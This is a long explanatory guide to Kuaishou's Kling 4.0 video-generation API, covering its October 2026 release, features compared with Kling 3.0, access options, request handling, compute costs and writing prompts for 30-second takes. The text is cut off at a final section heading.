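# The Kling 4.0 video model API: what Kuaishou launched, how to use it and how to judge it

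## What Kuaishou launched in October 2026

On the evening of 21 October 2026, Beijing time, the Chinese company Kling AI opened the application programming interface (API) of Kling 4.0, its newest model for generating video. The API lets other companies' software request videos from Kling's servers. Each request includes a prompt, which is a written description of the video, and can also include pictures, clips or voice samples as guidance. The servers return a video of 3 to 30 seconds with sound.

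温's *Kling 4.0 API正式首发上线* (2026), published in National Business Daily at 23:23 that night, said the service would open in stages to business customers and developers worldwide, so some developers may have had to wait after the launch date. Ten third-party platforms, which offer the model through their own applications or APIs, had it immediately, according to 爱范儿's *Kling 4.0 API正式首发* (2026). Only one sentence of 温's notice is about the API. The rest describes the model, in nearly the same words as 新浪网's *可灵AI将于10月推出全新Kling 4.0* (2026), published more than three weeks earlier. Judging by these announcements, the API launch gave businesses a way to build on the model but did not add to what it can do.

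### Kuaishou and Kling AI

Kuaishou Technology runs a Chinese short-video platform and earns money mainly from advertising and live streaming. It released the first Kling model in June 2024, according to China Daily's *Video generation AI creating new niche* (2025), after OpenAI's Sora model had drawn wide attention to AI video generation.

Kling has since become a separate company, though Kuaishou still controls it. According to 杨's *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*, a report for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, the subsidiary has its own offices and team, and Kuaishou kept the majority of the shares after a first round of outside funding in July 2026. News coverage uses the two companies' names almost interchangeably, so "Kuaishou's Kling 4.0" and "Kling AI's Kling 4.0" refer to the same product.

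The company says it has more than 100 million users in 224 countries and regions, and more than 50,000 business customers. These figures come from the release text that 杨 (2026) published on the technology site DoNews, *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出*. The number of business customers matters more for an API, since businesses build software on it.

Kling AI's *Meet Kling Image 4.0* (18 November 2026) introduces a separate model that makes still images. The two models share a version number, but nothing in the video model's launch depends on the image model.

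### How a diffusion model turns text into video

Video generators like Kling are diffusion models, which produce a picture or video by removing noise from random data in many steps. Kling AI's launch announcements give no details of Kling 4.0's architecture, so what follows is the general method.

Training starts from a large collection of videos with captions. The developers mix random noise into each video, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing of the original is visible, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise. In the standard notation the noisy version is

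x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where x_0 is the original video, ε is the random noise, and a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. The network receives x_t, t and the caption, and training adjusts it until the average squared difference between its estimate and the true ε is small.

To generate a video, the program works in reverse. It starts with pure noise, uses the network to compute an estimate, subtracts part of that estimate, and repeats this, typically for some tens of steps, until a clean video remains. The prompt influences every step. A text encoder first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts these into lists of numbers for the network. Many systems also compute a second estimate without the prompt and exaggerate the difference between the two, which makes the video follow the prompt more closely. Because the starting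 noise is random, the same prompt normally gives a different video each time.

Video is much harder to generate than a still picture because it contains so much more data. At 24 frames a second, a 30-second clip has 720 frames, which in 1080p (1,920 by 1,080 pixels) makes about 1.5 billion pixels. Models therefore usually work on a compressed version, cut into small blocks, or tokens, that each cover a patch of the picture over a few frames. In the common design, the network compares every block with every other block, which is how a face can stay the same from the first second to the last. But a clip twice as long has twice as many blocks and four times as many pairs to compare. Developers have ways to reduce that computation, but going from 15 to 30 seconds in one generation is still a bigger step than the doubling in length suggests.

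### The release in three steps

Kling AI announced Kling 4.0 on 28 September and promised the full release for October. It released Kling 4.0 Flash, the lighter and cheaper version, the same day, first to holders of its top "black gold" annual membership. 杨 (2026), in *快手可灵 AI Kling 4.0 将于 10 月上线，支持 4K HDR 与 30 秒视频生成*, reproduced the company's full feature list on DoNews the next morning. Some film-makers also had access to Kling 4.0 in closed testing in September, including the South Korean director Kim Sung-su, who used it for a scene in a short film where passengers share a train carriage with giant insects. That example comes from the company's release text, and the company has a strong incentive to pick its best case.

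The second step came on 15 October, when Kling AI opened the full model to its own users. It also connected the model to a command-line program and to a server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which AI agents call outside services. Some users could therefore control Kling 4.0 from software before the API launched on 21 October. The API added the ordinary commercial route for building the model into a product for other people.

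Kling 3.0 also went to the top-paying subscribers first. At its release, The Decoder's *Chinese AI video model Kling 3.0 takes another step* reported that Ultra subscribers had exclusive early access and that details on general release and the API were not yet available.

Published dates for all three steps differ slightly:

- For the API, 财经网's *可灵新模型Kling4.0API上线* (2026) gives 22 October. The item went online at 09:40 that morning, so this looks like the date of reporting.
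- For the full release, 东方财富网's *AI影视火爆 可灵Kling 4.0重磅发布* (2026) has the morning of 15 October, while 钛媒体's *可灵4.0正式全量上线* has the company announcing it that evening. Both can be true if the model went live some hours before the announcement, though neither outlet spells this out.
- For the first announcement, Morphic's *Kling 4.0*, the product page of a third-party platform, gives 27 September. Muapi, which resells access to AI models, gives 28 September, as the Chinese press does. Beijing is 15 hours ahead of California at that time of year, so a release note posted before three in the afternoon on the 28th would carry the earlier date there. The Chinese reports speak of the evening, however, and the time zone explains the gap only if the note went up some hours before the press picked it up.

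### What changed from Kling 3.0

The previous version, Kling 3.0, dates from February 2026. Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Model User Guide* (2026) covers most of the points on which the two versions can be compared.

| | Kling 3.0 | Kling 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one take | 3 to 15 seconds | 3 to 30 seconds |
| Images the video must match | Start frame and end frame | Up to 10 keyframes, plus first and last frame control |
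| Prompt length | Lower; the guide gives no figure | Up to 8,000 tokens |
| Aspect ratios | No 21:9 | Adds 21:9 ultra-wide |
| Sound | Made together with the picture; dialogue in 5 languages | The same, now in stereo; 9 languages named |

In this report, a take is the video that one generation request returns, even if it contains several shots. A keyframe is a still image that the video must match at a given point.

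The first two rows probably matter most, and they are connected. With only a start and an end frame, the model has to fill the 15 seconds of a clip without guidance. A 30-second clip with the same two frames would double the room for error. Ten keyframes spread evenly over 30 seconds, with one at each end, cut the longest unguided stretch to about 3.3 seconds. But a user who supplies them does a good part of the director's work and has to produce ten consistent images first.

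The new prompt limit of 8,000 tokens is about 6,000 words by the usual rule of thumb for English, though Kling may count tokens differently. Few people will write that much about half a minute of film, but the limit could help with detailed shot lists. Kuaishou also says the model expands and polishes prompts automatically, so the text behind a finished video may differ from what the user typed.

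Sound changed less than the launch material suggests. Kling 2.6, the model before 3.0, already generated sound and picture together, as Kuaishou's *Kling AI Launches Video 2.6 Model* shows. Version 3.0 supported Chinese, English, Japanese, Korean and Spanish, and 4.0 adds Portuguese, German, French and Hindi. The eight accents and dialects that Kuaishou names for 4.0, from Sichuanese to Indian English, are the same ones it named for 3.0. The company claims better quality on all of them, but readers can't confirm that from a feature list.

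Several other functions in the October publicity were not new either. Kling 3.0 could already put several shots into one take and keep a character consistent using a saved "element" built from a few images or a short video. Kling 4.0 seems to raise the limits of an existing tool, with keyframes as the main new control.

### Announced features and usable features

Three features in the headlines need to be discussed separately because Kling AI announced them before customers could use them, or at least before it was clear that they could.

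The first is 4K resolution (3,840 by 2,160 pixels), which has four times as many pixels as 1080p. The second is 10-bit HDR (high dynamic range). 10-bit video stores 1,024 levels for each of the three colour channels, compared with 256 in ordinary video. The extra levels and a wider range of brightness preserve detail in backlit scenes, night scenes and neon light, and give an editor more room to adjust colours afterwards. The third is repeated extension, in which the model continues an existing clip several times, to a total length of up to 2 minutes.

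The table below gives the status of these features, and of three others for comparison, in Kling AI's two announcements and on Morphic's undated product page.

| Feature | Announcement, 28 September | Release text, 15 October | Morphic, undated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-second takes | Due in October | Available | Available |
| 1080p | Named only with HDR, "coming soon" | "Will" be supported | Available |
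| 4K | Named only with HDR, "coming soon" | "Will" be supported | Listed by Kuaishou, not offered on Morphic |
| 21:9 format | Supported | "Will" be supported | Listed as new in 4.0 |
| 10-bit HDR | "Coming soon" | Supported | "Coming soon" |
| Extension to 2 minutes | "Coming soon" | To follow later | "Coming soon" |

Read literally, the October column means that HDR worked on release day but plain 1080p was still to come, even though Kling 3.0 had offered 1080p since February. More likely, the wording is loose and may have meant HDR at those resolutions, as the September text put it.

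Press reports made the confusion worse. 钛媒体 listed 4K and 1080p output in 10-bit HDR as a feature of the released model and didn't mention a delay. 杨 at Wallstreetcn marked HDR as coming soon but described the 2-minute extension as already supported.

Morphic's page is more trustworthy on this point than a headline taken from a press release. Morphic sells access to Kling 4.0 and would gain from advertising HDR and long extensions, yet on the page where it offers the model, it reports that Kling lists both as coming soon. However, the page's sample clips came from Kling 3.0, by Morphic's account, and a reseller's page can lag behind the original.

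4K output is older than Kling 4.0. Kling AI announced a "native" 4K mode in April 2026, meaning that the model generates the video at that resolution and no other program enlarges it afterwards. For the new version, Kuaishou lists 4K for the full model, but Morphic stops at 1080p and Flash stops at 720p. A buyer who needs 4K should check that the platform offers it before paying.

The status of HDR and the 2-minute extension in December 2026 is unconfirmed, because Morphic's page is undated. On 18 November, the menu on Kling AI's own site still linked to user guides for the 3.0 video models but to none for 4.0. This is only weak evidence that features were still changing, since the menu may simply not have been updated. Until Kling's release notes list both features as live, it is safer to plan for standard dynamic range and single takes of at most 30 seconds. A 2-minute scene then needs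 at least four takes, which the user has to join in an editing program.

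## Getting access and sending a request

Users can access Kling 4.0 through Kling AI's own API, a reseller's API, or a finished application that needs no programming. These options differ in their features and limits, who the contract is with, and how many companies handle the uploaded material.

### Own API, third-party API or finished application

Ten platforms offered the model as soon as the API opened, according to the launch notice on 东方财富网. Most are video-making applications, so their users got access to Kling 4.0 without writing code.

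| Launch platform | Kind of product |
|---|---|
| iQIYI Nadou Pro | Film and series production tool from the Chinese streaming service iQIYI |
| Higgsfield | Web application for AI video |
| LibTV | AI video workspace from the Chinese company LiblibAI |
| Magnific (Freepik) | Stock library and creative suite |
| Meitu | Chinese maker of photo and video editing apps |
| OpenArt | Web application for AI images and video |
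| OiiOii | AI animation tool |
| TapNow | Visual canvas for linking generation steps |
| Tencent Design Miora | Design tool from the Chinese internet company Tencent |
| updream | AI creation service; the notice gives only the name |

Magnific also runs an API for developers. Its reference page *Kling 4K T2V* predates the 4.0 launch and covers an older Kling model with clips of 3 to 15 seconds. Developers should check that the API also offers 4.0 before planning to use it.

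Several companies not on the launch list also offer the model. Adobe has it in Firefly, its application for AI-generated media, and Morphic has it in its video application. Runware and Muapi sell API access to many companies' models. Runware's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 4K* refers to Kling VIDEO 4.0 and 4.0 Flash as newer models in the same family.

These platforms don't all offer the same features. Muapi and Morphic offer Kling 4.0 only up to 1080p. Firefly users can set a first frame, a last frame and several in between, and choose the length, aspect ratio and resolution from menus.

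Product names can mislead too. Muapi's *Kling 4 API (Kling 4.0 & Kling 4.0 Flash)* lists six "native" endpoints (addresses that each accept one kind of request) that run the new models. Muapi also sells "Kling 4" variants called Standard, Pro, 4K, Omni and Motion Control, which still run on its existing Kling service. A customer who picks the 4K variant is therefore probably buying an older model under the new name. The endpoints for the new models are labelled Kling 4.0 or Kling 4.0 Flash.

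Kling AI's own API has the simplest contract, with one supplier and one set of terms. The documentation menu on Kling AI's site lists separate terms of service, a privacy policy and a service level agreement for the API, which sets out how reliable the service has to be. That matters to a business that builds a product on it. New features will presumably appear here first. However, 温 reported that access is opening gradually, so a new customer may have to wait.

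A third-party API suits a product that uses several video models, because one key and one request format cover all of them, but the developer then depends on the reseller for features, prices and support. Large cloud companies also resell Kling. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Kling*, which was written before 4.0, the service is available only in the Beijing region, and calls fail if the key, the model and the endpoint belong to different regions. The Beijing limit may be an advantage for a Chinese company that already keeps its data there, but it rules the service out for most others.

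Finished applications are the quickest way to make a single clip, and they often include editing tools. In Adobe's *Generate videos using Kling*, also from before 4.0, the new clip goes straight into a project where the user can trim it and combine it with other footage. But an application can't easily produce 500 product videos overnight from a spreadsheet.

Kling is a closed model that users can't run on their own computers, so their prompts, photos and voice samples leave their control however they access it. A reseller or application adds at least one more company that handles this material. Someone working with confidential material, such as an unreleased product or an actor's face, should read the privacy terms of each company involved.

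For one clip or a trial, an app is enough. For a product, Kling AI's own API is the better default once the account has access. A third-party API makes sense for developers who are still waiting for access or who also need other models.

### Kling 4.0 or Flash

Whichever route they take, users usually have to choose between the full model and Flash. The table shows what each can do on Muapi.

| | Kling 4.0 | Kling 4.0 Flash |
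|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 to 30 seconds | 3 to 20 seconds |
| Resolution | 720p or 1080p | 720p |
| Keyframes | First, up to 8 in the middle, last | First only |
| Separate voice samples | Up to 3 | None; a voice must belong to a saved element |
| Aspect ratios | 16:9, 9:16, 1:1, 21:9 | The same |
| Sound | Yes | Yes |

At 720p, Flash costs about 40% less per second than the full model when the request includes no reference video. Morphic recommends using Flash for drafts, tests and large batches of social media clips, then moving the best version to the full model.

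The full model generates a new clip rather than sharpening the Flash draft, so a gesture or camera move that came out well in the draft may not come back. You can use a Flash draft to check whether the prompt is clear and the idea works, but not to test a 30-second take or a sequence of ten keyframes. Flash supports neither, and they are the two main reasons to use Kling 4.0. For those clips, it is better to draft with the full model at 720p and switch to 1080p at the end, though the final version will also be a new take.

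Flash makes most sense as the final model for short clips that people will watch on a phone.

### One request, from key to file

A video API handles requests asynchronously, so the server returns an identifier at once and the finished video some minutes later. Kling AI's *Text to Video* documents each step, but it predates Kling 4.0. The newest model it lists is `kling-v3`, and the longest clip is 15 seconds. The steps below follow that documentation. The model name, and possibly the endpoint, will be different for 4.0, so developers need to look both up before writing code.

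A developer first needs an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. The program sends the key with every request. Anyone who has it can spend the account's money, so it belongs on the developer's server and never in an app or web page that customers can open.

Next, the program sends the order to the endpoint for text-to-video. A short request looks like this:

```
POST /v1/videos/text2video
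Host: api-singapore.klingai.com
Authorization: Bearer YOUR_API_KEY
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "model_name": "kling-v3",
  "prompt": "A baker opens the shutters of a small shop at dawn",
  "duration": "10",
  "mode": "pro",
  "sound": "on",
  "aspect_ratio": "16:9",
  "external_task_id": "bakery-001"
}
```

The server accepts a request with most of these fields missing and fills in default values:

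| Field | What it sets | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `model_name` | Version of the model | `kling-v1` |
| `duration` | Length in seconds, in quotation marks | `5` |
| `mode` | `std` for 720p, `pro` for 1080p, `4k` for 4K | `std` |
| `sound` | Whether the clip has sound | `off` |
| `aspect_ratio` | Shape of the picture | `16:9` |

Under these rules, a request containing only a prompt produces a silent, five-second 720p clip from the first Kling model. Kling AI also renamed the field `model` to `model_name`, and old code that still uses `model` gets version 1 without an error message. If a first test looks surprisingly bad, the model name is the first thing to check.

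Some limits on this list are too low for 4.0. Kling AI's older documentation allows 2,500 characters in a prompt and three aspect ratios. According to the release text that 杨 published, 4.0 accepts prompts of up to 8,000 tokens, and Muapi also offers a 21:9 aspect ratio. A program that checks requests against the old limits would reject valid 4.0 requests.

The server returns a `task_id` and a status, which is `submitted`, `processing`, `succeed` or `failed`. A program that checks for `succeeded` instead of `succeed` will never detect that the task has finished.

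A program can find out when the video is ready by polling or through a callback. To poll, it repeatedly sends a GET request to the same path with the task identifier at the end. To use a callback, the developer puts a web address in the `callback_url` field, and Kling's server sends a message there whenever the task's status changes. Polling is easier to set up and works from a laptop. Callbacks avoid many unnecessary requests when many tasks are running, but they need a server that is reachable from the internet, and a message can get lost. It is safer to use callbacks and also poll occasionally for tasks that have gone too long without an update.

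Published waiting times are all for older models. Alibaba Cloud gives 1 to 5 minutes as typical. Hugging Face's *Kling API*, a community description of Kling 3.0 as sold by the reseller Apiframe, gives about 135 seconds. Runware's example five-second 4K clip from Kling 3.0 took just under 2 minutes. A 30-second take from 4.0 will probably take longer, so a program that stops checking after 5 minutes may miss videos that are still being generated. Checking the status every 10 or 15 seconds is often enough.

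The optional field `external_task_id` holds a name that the developer chooses, which must be unique within the account. If the connection breaks after the program sends a request but before the response arrives, the developer can't tell whether the task exists, and sending the request again could mean paying twice. With this field set, the program can look up `bakery-001` on the server before resending.

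Once the status is `succeed`, the response contains a download URL for the video. Kling AI deletes the files after 30 days, so the program should save a copy immediately and never put Kling's URL in a web page. Runware's API for Kling 3.0 instead lets customers set the file's lifetime, which can be as short as 60 seconds, or have the video sent to their own storage.

Muapi's process for 4.0 is much the same. You send a request with an API key, get back a request identifier, then poll for the result or receive it through a callback. Its field names differ, so the example above won't work there unchanged.

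### Parallel tasks, errors and failed videos

Kling AI limits how many tasks an account can run at the same time. Each video task takes one slot, however long the clip is, according to a copy of the company's rate-limit rules saved in May 2026. When all slots are full, the server rejects the next request with error 1303. The company recommends waiting at least a second before retrying, and waiting longer after each further rejection.

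Because videos take minutes to generate, a queue works better than repeated attempts. The program keeps a list of waiting requests and sends one whenever a slot becomes free. The number of slots limits how many clips an account can produce. With five slots and three minutes per clip, for example, the maximum is 100 clips an hour. If longer clips take nine minutes each, the maximum falls to about 33.

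The number of slots is set by the highest limit among the prepaid packages a customer has bought. With one package for 5 parallel tasks and another for 10, an account can run 10 at once, not 15. Under Kling AI's own rules, a further package raises the limit only if it is at a higher level, although ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, describes the limit as fixed whatever a customer buys. A business that expects sudden peaks in demand should therefore compare the packages' limits before paying, as well as the number of videos they cover.

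Error 1303 means that the server never accepted the task, so the program can resubmit it unchanged. If a task starts but fails later, the `task_status_msg` field gives the reason, such as a content filter. A prompt that the filter has stopped will usually fail again until someone changes it.

ConductAtlas also reports that Kling AI doesn't charge for failed generations. The developer can check this in the status response, which shows how much the task cost. A generation counts as failed only if it produces no video, so the developer still pays for a video in which the baker has six fingers or the shop sign is unreadable. Resellers may handle failed tasks differently, and neither these rules nor the parallel limits are confirmed for 4.0.

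### Access for AI agents and from the command line

Kling AI also lets users request videos through AI agents, which are assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude, that can use outside tools. Agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Kling's server gives the agent a list of available actions and the inputs each one needs, and the agent fills in the inputs from the user's plain-language request.

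Kling AI's *Model Context Protocol MCP* (2026) explained this connection in August, and the release on 15 October added Kling 4.0 to it. According to 杨, agents can now use the model's reference and keyframe functions.

Kling AI's *MCP Agent Tutorial* (2026) describes the setup in Claude:

1. Open "Customize", then "Connectors", and choose "Add custom connector".
2. Enter the server address, `kling.ai/mcp`, which is for international accounts.
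3. Sign in to Kling and authorise the connection.
4. Switch the connector on in the conversation.

In a company account, an administrator may have to allow the connector first. A good first step, which is free, is to ask the agent which Kling actions and models it can use and tell it not to generate anything yet. Kling AI also recommends this, since the available models and settings can change. The agent's answer can also show whether 4.0 is available on the user's account.

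The address matters because other companies run servers with similar names. The setup instructions on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, include a server called "kling" whose address belongs to Ace Data Cloud, a reseller. A user who copies those instructions sends prompts and payments to Ace Data Cloud, under its terms.

The command-line program does the same job for people who work in a terminal or write scripts. According to *kling-cli*, a set of instructions that teaches agents to use it, the program communicates with Kling through MCP. The command `who_am_i` shows the models and settings open to the account. Generating a video follows the same asynchronous process as in the API, with different names. `text_to_video` starts a task and returns a `generationId`, and `query_tasks` checks whether the video is ready.

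Agents are most useful for batches, such as one short video for each of 40 dresses. The agent keeps track of which photo goes with which prompt, sends 40 separate tasks and collects the results. If it misunderstands the request, it can also use up a lot of credits. Kling AI suggests having the agent show the planned inputs first, then make about three test videos before the rest. If all three have the same fault, the user corrects the shared instruction once.

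MCP and the command line work through a user's own Kling account, which suits a person or a small team making their own videos. A company that wants its customers to generate videos inside its product needs an API, along with its own key, queue and storage.

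## Generating a 30-second take from a prompt

An API request for a 30-second take differs from one for a 5-second take only in the duration value. The longer take requires far more computation, and its prompt has to cover six times as much screen time.

### Why length is expensive

The calculation below uses figures from Wan 2.1, an open video model from Alibaba, so it illustrates the scale of the problem but doesn't measure Kling.

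Wan's encoder shrinks a video by a factor of 8 in width, 8 in height and 4 in time. The network then groups the result into squares of 2 by 2, and each square becomes one token. For a video of height H and width W in pixels, with T frames after the first, the Wan Team's *Wan* (2025) gives the number of tokens as

L = (1 + T/4) × H/16 × W/16

At 720p, one compressed frame has 80 × 45 = 3,600 tokens. The 720 frames of a 30-second clip shrink to about 180 compressed frames, or roughly 650,000 tokens. Full attention compares every token with every other token.

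| Length at 720p | Tokens | Pairs to compare | Relative to 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 108,000 | 12 billion | 1 |
| 15 seconds | 324,000 | 105 billion | 9 |
| 30 seconds | 648,000 | 420 billion | 36 |

The network goes through these pairs in every layer, and again at every denoising step.

The total computing time grows a little more slowly, because other parts of the network process each token separately and their work only doubles when the clip's length doubles. If the comparisons take up a share p of the computing time for the shorter clip, doubling the length multiplies the total by 2(1 − p) + 4p, or 2 + 2p. According to the Wan Team, p can reach 95% in training at a million tokens, which gives a factor of 3.9. With p at 50%, the factor is 3.

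Higher resolution adds to the problem. A 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p frame, so a 30-second clip at 1080p would have nearly 1.5 million tokens and about five times as many token pairs as at 720p.

CogVideoX and Hunyuan compress video by the same overall ratio as Wan, but LTX compresses it more heavily, by a factor of 8 in time and 32 in both height and width, according to *Taming Diffusion Transformer for Efficient Mobile Video Generation in Seconds* (2025). At that ratio, the 30-second clip would have only about 81,000 tokens, but each would represent a much larger piece of the video. Kling's token count could therefore be well below 650,000.

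To generate long takes, a model needs long training clips as well as computing power. Even Wan's last pre-training stage used 5-second clips. Clips that short can show how a person turns round, but not whether she is still wearing the same coat half a minute later.

### What the Kling team has published

The Kling team has described parts of its technology in at least three technical reports. None of them covers Kling 4.0.

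The most useful is the Kling Team's *Kling-Omni Technical Report* (2025), from December of that year, which describes the model Kling O1. Kling AI names O1 as one of two models on which it built version 3.0, so the report covers an ancestor of 4.0, two steps back. O1 has three main parts:

- The Prompt Enhancer is a language model that also processes images. It rewrites the user's input before any video generation starts.
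- The Omni-Generator is a diffusion model that processes text and picture tokens together and produces a low-resolution video.
- The super-resolution module enlarges that video and adds fine detail, using the original prompt and reference images as a guide.

This division keeps the comparisons that need the most compute at low resolution. The super-resolution module also avoids full attention by comparing each token only with others in the same window, a limited region of the video. Its compute therefore grows in proportion to the clip's length rather than the square of that length. In every second layer, the windows shift by half their size so information can pass between neighbouring regions.

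The biggest published reduction in computation comes from distillation, in which the developers train a faster copy of a model to reproduce the results of the slow one. Distillation cut the number of network runs O1 needed for one video from 150 to 10. That 15-fold reduction would more than offset the extra computation needed to double a clip's length, although computation would still rise just as steeply with each further doubling.

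After the main training, the Kling Team generated several videos from the same input, each with different random noise, and asked people which was best. It then trained the model to make videos more like the preferred ones, focusing on movement and intact images. The team doesn't say how long these videos were, so it's unclear whether this step helps in the last ten seconds of a long take.

The report *Kling-Avatar* (September 2025) describes a separate system for talking portraits that handles length differently. It first generates a rough "blueprint" video of the whole performance, then takes keyframes from it and generates the short clips between them in parallel. With full attention, six 5-second clips together need a sixth as many comparisons as one 30-second clip, but the system depends on the blueprint to make the clips fit together.

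The Kling Team's *Kling-MotionControl Technical Report* (March 2026) covers character animation, in which a character from a still picture copies the movements of a person in a video. It also describes a diffusion transformer with a Prompt Enhancer, and a distilled version that runs more than ten times as fast. The report doesn't link the system to a numbered Kling version.

Kling 4.0 probably keeps the Prompt Enhancer in some form, because the launch text describes the same function. It is unknown whether Kling 4.0 uses full attention over all 30 seconds, windows, or something like a blueprint. Kuaishou calls the 30-second output "native", which could describe any of the three.

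### How to write the prompt

Kling AI's formula for text prompts covers subject, movement, scene, camera language and lighting. The company published it in November 2025 for clips of 5 or 10 seconds, where one sentence on each part is enough. A prompt for a 30-second take also needs to give the order of events.

The simplest way to set that order is to write times into the prompt. Morphic's example for Kling 4.0 gives the first 8 seconds to rain on a shop window and the next 12 to the owner turning the sign to "open". A timed section like this is often called a beat. The times are ordinary text, not exact edit points, so a beat may start a little early or late.

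The launch text that 杨 published lists these camera moves: pushing in, pulling back, panning, moving sideways, following and orbiting. They are good ones to start with, since the company says it worked on them. Kling AI's prompt guide for version 3.0 recommends adding a speed, such as a slow push-in for suspense or a steady tracking shot for action that viewers need to follow.

Tying a camera move to an event also helps. 数字生命卡兹克 (2026) printed several prompts in full in *可灵4.0深夜上线，支持30秒一镜到底，熟悉的可灵回来了*, a review on the news site ifeng. In one, the camera moves behind a basketball player as he releases a jump shot, then follows the ball into the net. Another describes a fight in a lift and leaves few gaps because each action leads to the next: a man dodges a punch, catches the attacker's wrist and turns to elbow him. The end of the prompt specifies one continuous shot, clear action and no slow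 motion.

You may also have to explain in the prompt what an attached picture is for. 差评's *我让香蕉猫去北极拍恐怖片* (2026), another ifeng review, describes a test with a hand-drawn sketch of a jumping attack. The reviewer wanted a film scene, but the scene the model generated had a stick figure as its hero. The reviewer fixed this by telling the model to leave out everything to do with stick figures.

In the Wan illustration, a prompt at the 8,000-token limit would add only about 1% to the tokens of a 30-second clip. But a clip that long has room for perhaps four or five clear actions, which take far fewer than 8,000 tokens to describe.

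### What prompt expansion changes

According to 杨, the company says Kling 4.0's automatic prompt expansion brings a director's thinking to the text. The O1 report explains more clearly what such a step does. The Kling Team trained the Prompt Enhancer to turn users' varied requests into text that resembles the captions in the training data. The training rewarded factual accuracy, rich content, plausible events and similarity to high-quality training examples.

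The expansion helps when a prompt is short. "A baker opens the shutters of a small shop at dawn" describes perhaps five seconds of action, and the expansion can add light, camera moves and something for the baker to do afterwards.

A detailed prompt contains more instructions that rewriting could drop or change. None of the published rewards directly measures whether the rewritten prompt keeps every instruction, and a reward for rich content favours additions. The rewrite may add passers-by to a street you wanted empty, or replace an unusual action with a more common one. The Kling Team hasn't published how often this happens, and the training for 4.0 may differ.

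You can reduce the risk by stating exclusions explicitly, such as "no one else appears", and by generating the same prompt two or three times before changing it. A detail missing from one video may be due to chance, but if it is missing from all of them, the wording or the expansion is the more likely cause. If the platform shows the expanded prompt, you can check whether the detail is there.

### One prompt worked through

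The following prompt puts the baker in a 30-second scene without dialogue. It is an example of the method, and you would have to run it to see how closely Kling 4.0 follows it.

```
One continuous 30-second shot with no cuts, at normal speed.
Place: a narrow cobbled street at dawn, wet from rain, with a
small bakery. Blue light outside, warm yellow light inside.
Person: a woman of about sixty with short grey hair, a white
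shirt and a dark blue apron. No one else appears.

0-7s: The camera stands still across the street. She folds back
two green shutters, one after the other.
7-14s: She walks in through the open door. The camera follows
her at walking pace.
14-22s: She stops at the counter and lifts a round loaf from a
tray with both hands. The camera stops behind her.
22-30s: She carries the loaf to the window, sets it on the sill
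and looks out. The camera orbits to her left side and holds
still for the last two seconds.

Her hair and clothes stay the same. The shutters stay open.
```

The prompt is about 150 words long. It starts with everything that should stay constant, then gives each beat one main action and one camera instruction. You can quickly check the times by acting out the scene with a stopwatch. If folding back the shutters takes you 12 seconds, the model will have to rush it or leave something out.

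The last camera move is an orbit because the camera follows the baker in from the street, which leaves the shop window behind it. Without the orbit, she could walk past the camera and the take might end on her back. Sketching a rough floor plan lets you catch mistakes like this before they cost money.

The final two seconds of stillness give an editor a clean place to cut. The prompt includes "at normal speed" because slow motion is an easy way to stretch too little action over 30 seconds.

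After the first result, it helps to change one thing at a time. If the baker reaches the counter but never picks up the loaf, adding more adjectives for the loaf probably won't help. It is better to remove one of the shutters from the prompt and use the extra seconds at the counter.

### Two trials: a street chase and a circus

The best public descriptions of long takes from Kling 4.0 come from 数字生命卡兹克, who tested it on the night of its release.

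For the first trial, the reviewer wanted a continuous shot of more than 20 seconds and supplied one picture of a man and one of a city. The prompt asked for a gang to chase the man through the streets, with the camera following him throughout. It also asked for him to knock over a fruit stall and interact with vehicles.

The reviewer was satisfied with the result overall and singled out a moment when the man falls against a cardboard box he has knocked over and the box briefly bends under his weight. The reviewer took this as a sign that the model handles physics better than before. It is a good detail, especially as the reviewer's summary of the prompt mentions no boxes, but one correct contact in one clip is little evidence of how often contacts go wrong. The review doesn't mention the vehicles again, so readers can't tell from the text whether that part of the prompt worked.

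The second trial was a 30-second circus scene from text alone. The long prompt combined many things that are hard for video models:

- a fast dive by the camera and a flight through a narrow curtain
- objects that pass in front of the camera and block the view
- several people in motion, a flock of pigeons, feathers and gold dust
- a sudden change from normal speed to slow motion, all in one shot

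The reviewer liked this clip and saw it as the case where the 30-second length is worthwhile. The reviewer reports no failures in either trial, but doesn't check the circus clip against each item in the prompt. A viewer could enjoy a clip like this and miss errors such as pigeons appearing too early or an acrobat disappearing behind the curtain.

The reviewer also chose which clips to show. The article mentions spending tens of thousands of credits in one evening and presents nine clips from Kling 4.0. At 450 credits for the longest 1080p take, 20,000 credits would cover about 44 such takes. Some credits may have gone to other settings, but the article probably omits most of the results. The reviewer recommends judging a model partly by how many attempts a usable clip needs, but doesn't give that number for these trials.

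The two clips show that Kling 4.0 can produce a convincing long take with a lot of movement, but not how often it does.

### How long takes fail

Many faults are easy to miss at first, because each moment looks right and only the comparison between moments reveals the error.

| Failure | How it shows | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Changing face or clothes | The hairline, skin tone or apron differs between the start and the end, often after the person has turned away | Describe fixed features once, keep the face in view, or add keyframes |
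| Drifting setting | A door moves, the light changes colour, or an object is gone when the camera returns | Use fewer objects and avoid returning to an earlier view |
| Skipped beat | An action is missing, or two actions merge into one | Cut a beat and give the others more time |
| Impossible contact | A hand passes through a tray, a loaf sticks to a palm, or feet slide over the ground | Reduce the number of contacts, or give the difficult one its own clip |

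The best evidence on changing faces comes from videos with cuts. In tests for *UnityShots* (2026), a system that generates several connected shots, the main failure in longer sequences was that clothing, facial details and framing drifted from the opening picture when the model had no way to keep them consistent. Kling produced better single shots than UnityShots but was less consistent from shot to shot when the camera angle changed. The tests date from June 2026, before version 4.0, and come from developers promoting their own system. They also don't cover a single continuous take, which has no cuts, but a person who leaves the frame and comes back creates a similar problem.

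Three passes are enough to check most takes. In the first, you compare the face, clothes and room in a frame from the beginning with those in one from the end. In the second, you play the clip at normal speed and check each beat against the prompt. In the third, you watch every moment of contact at quarter speed. Hands deserve the most attention. In its report on character animation, the Kling Team lists wrong hand movements, confusion about which limb is in front and colour drift among the faults it found in other systems.

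### When two shorter clips are better

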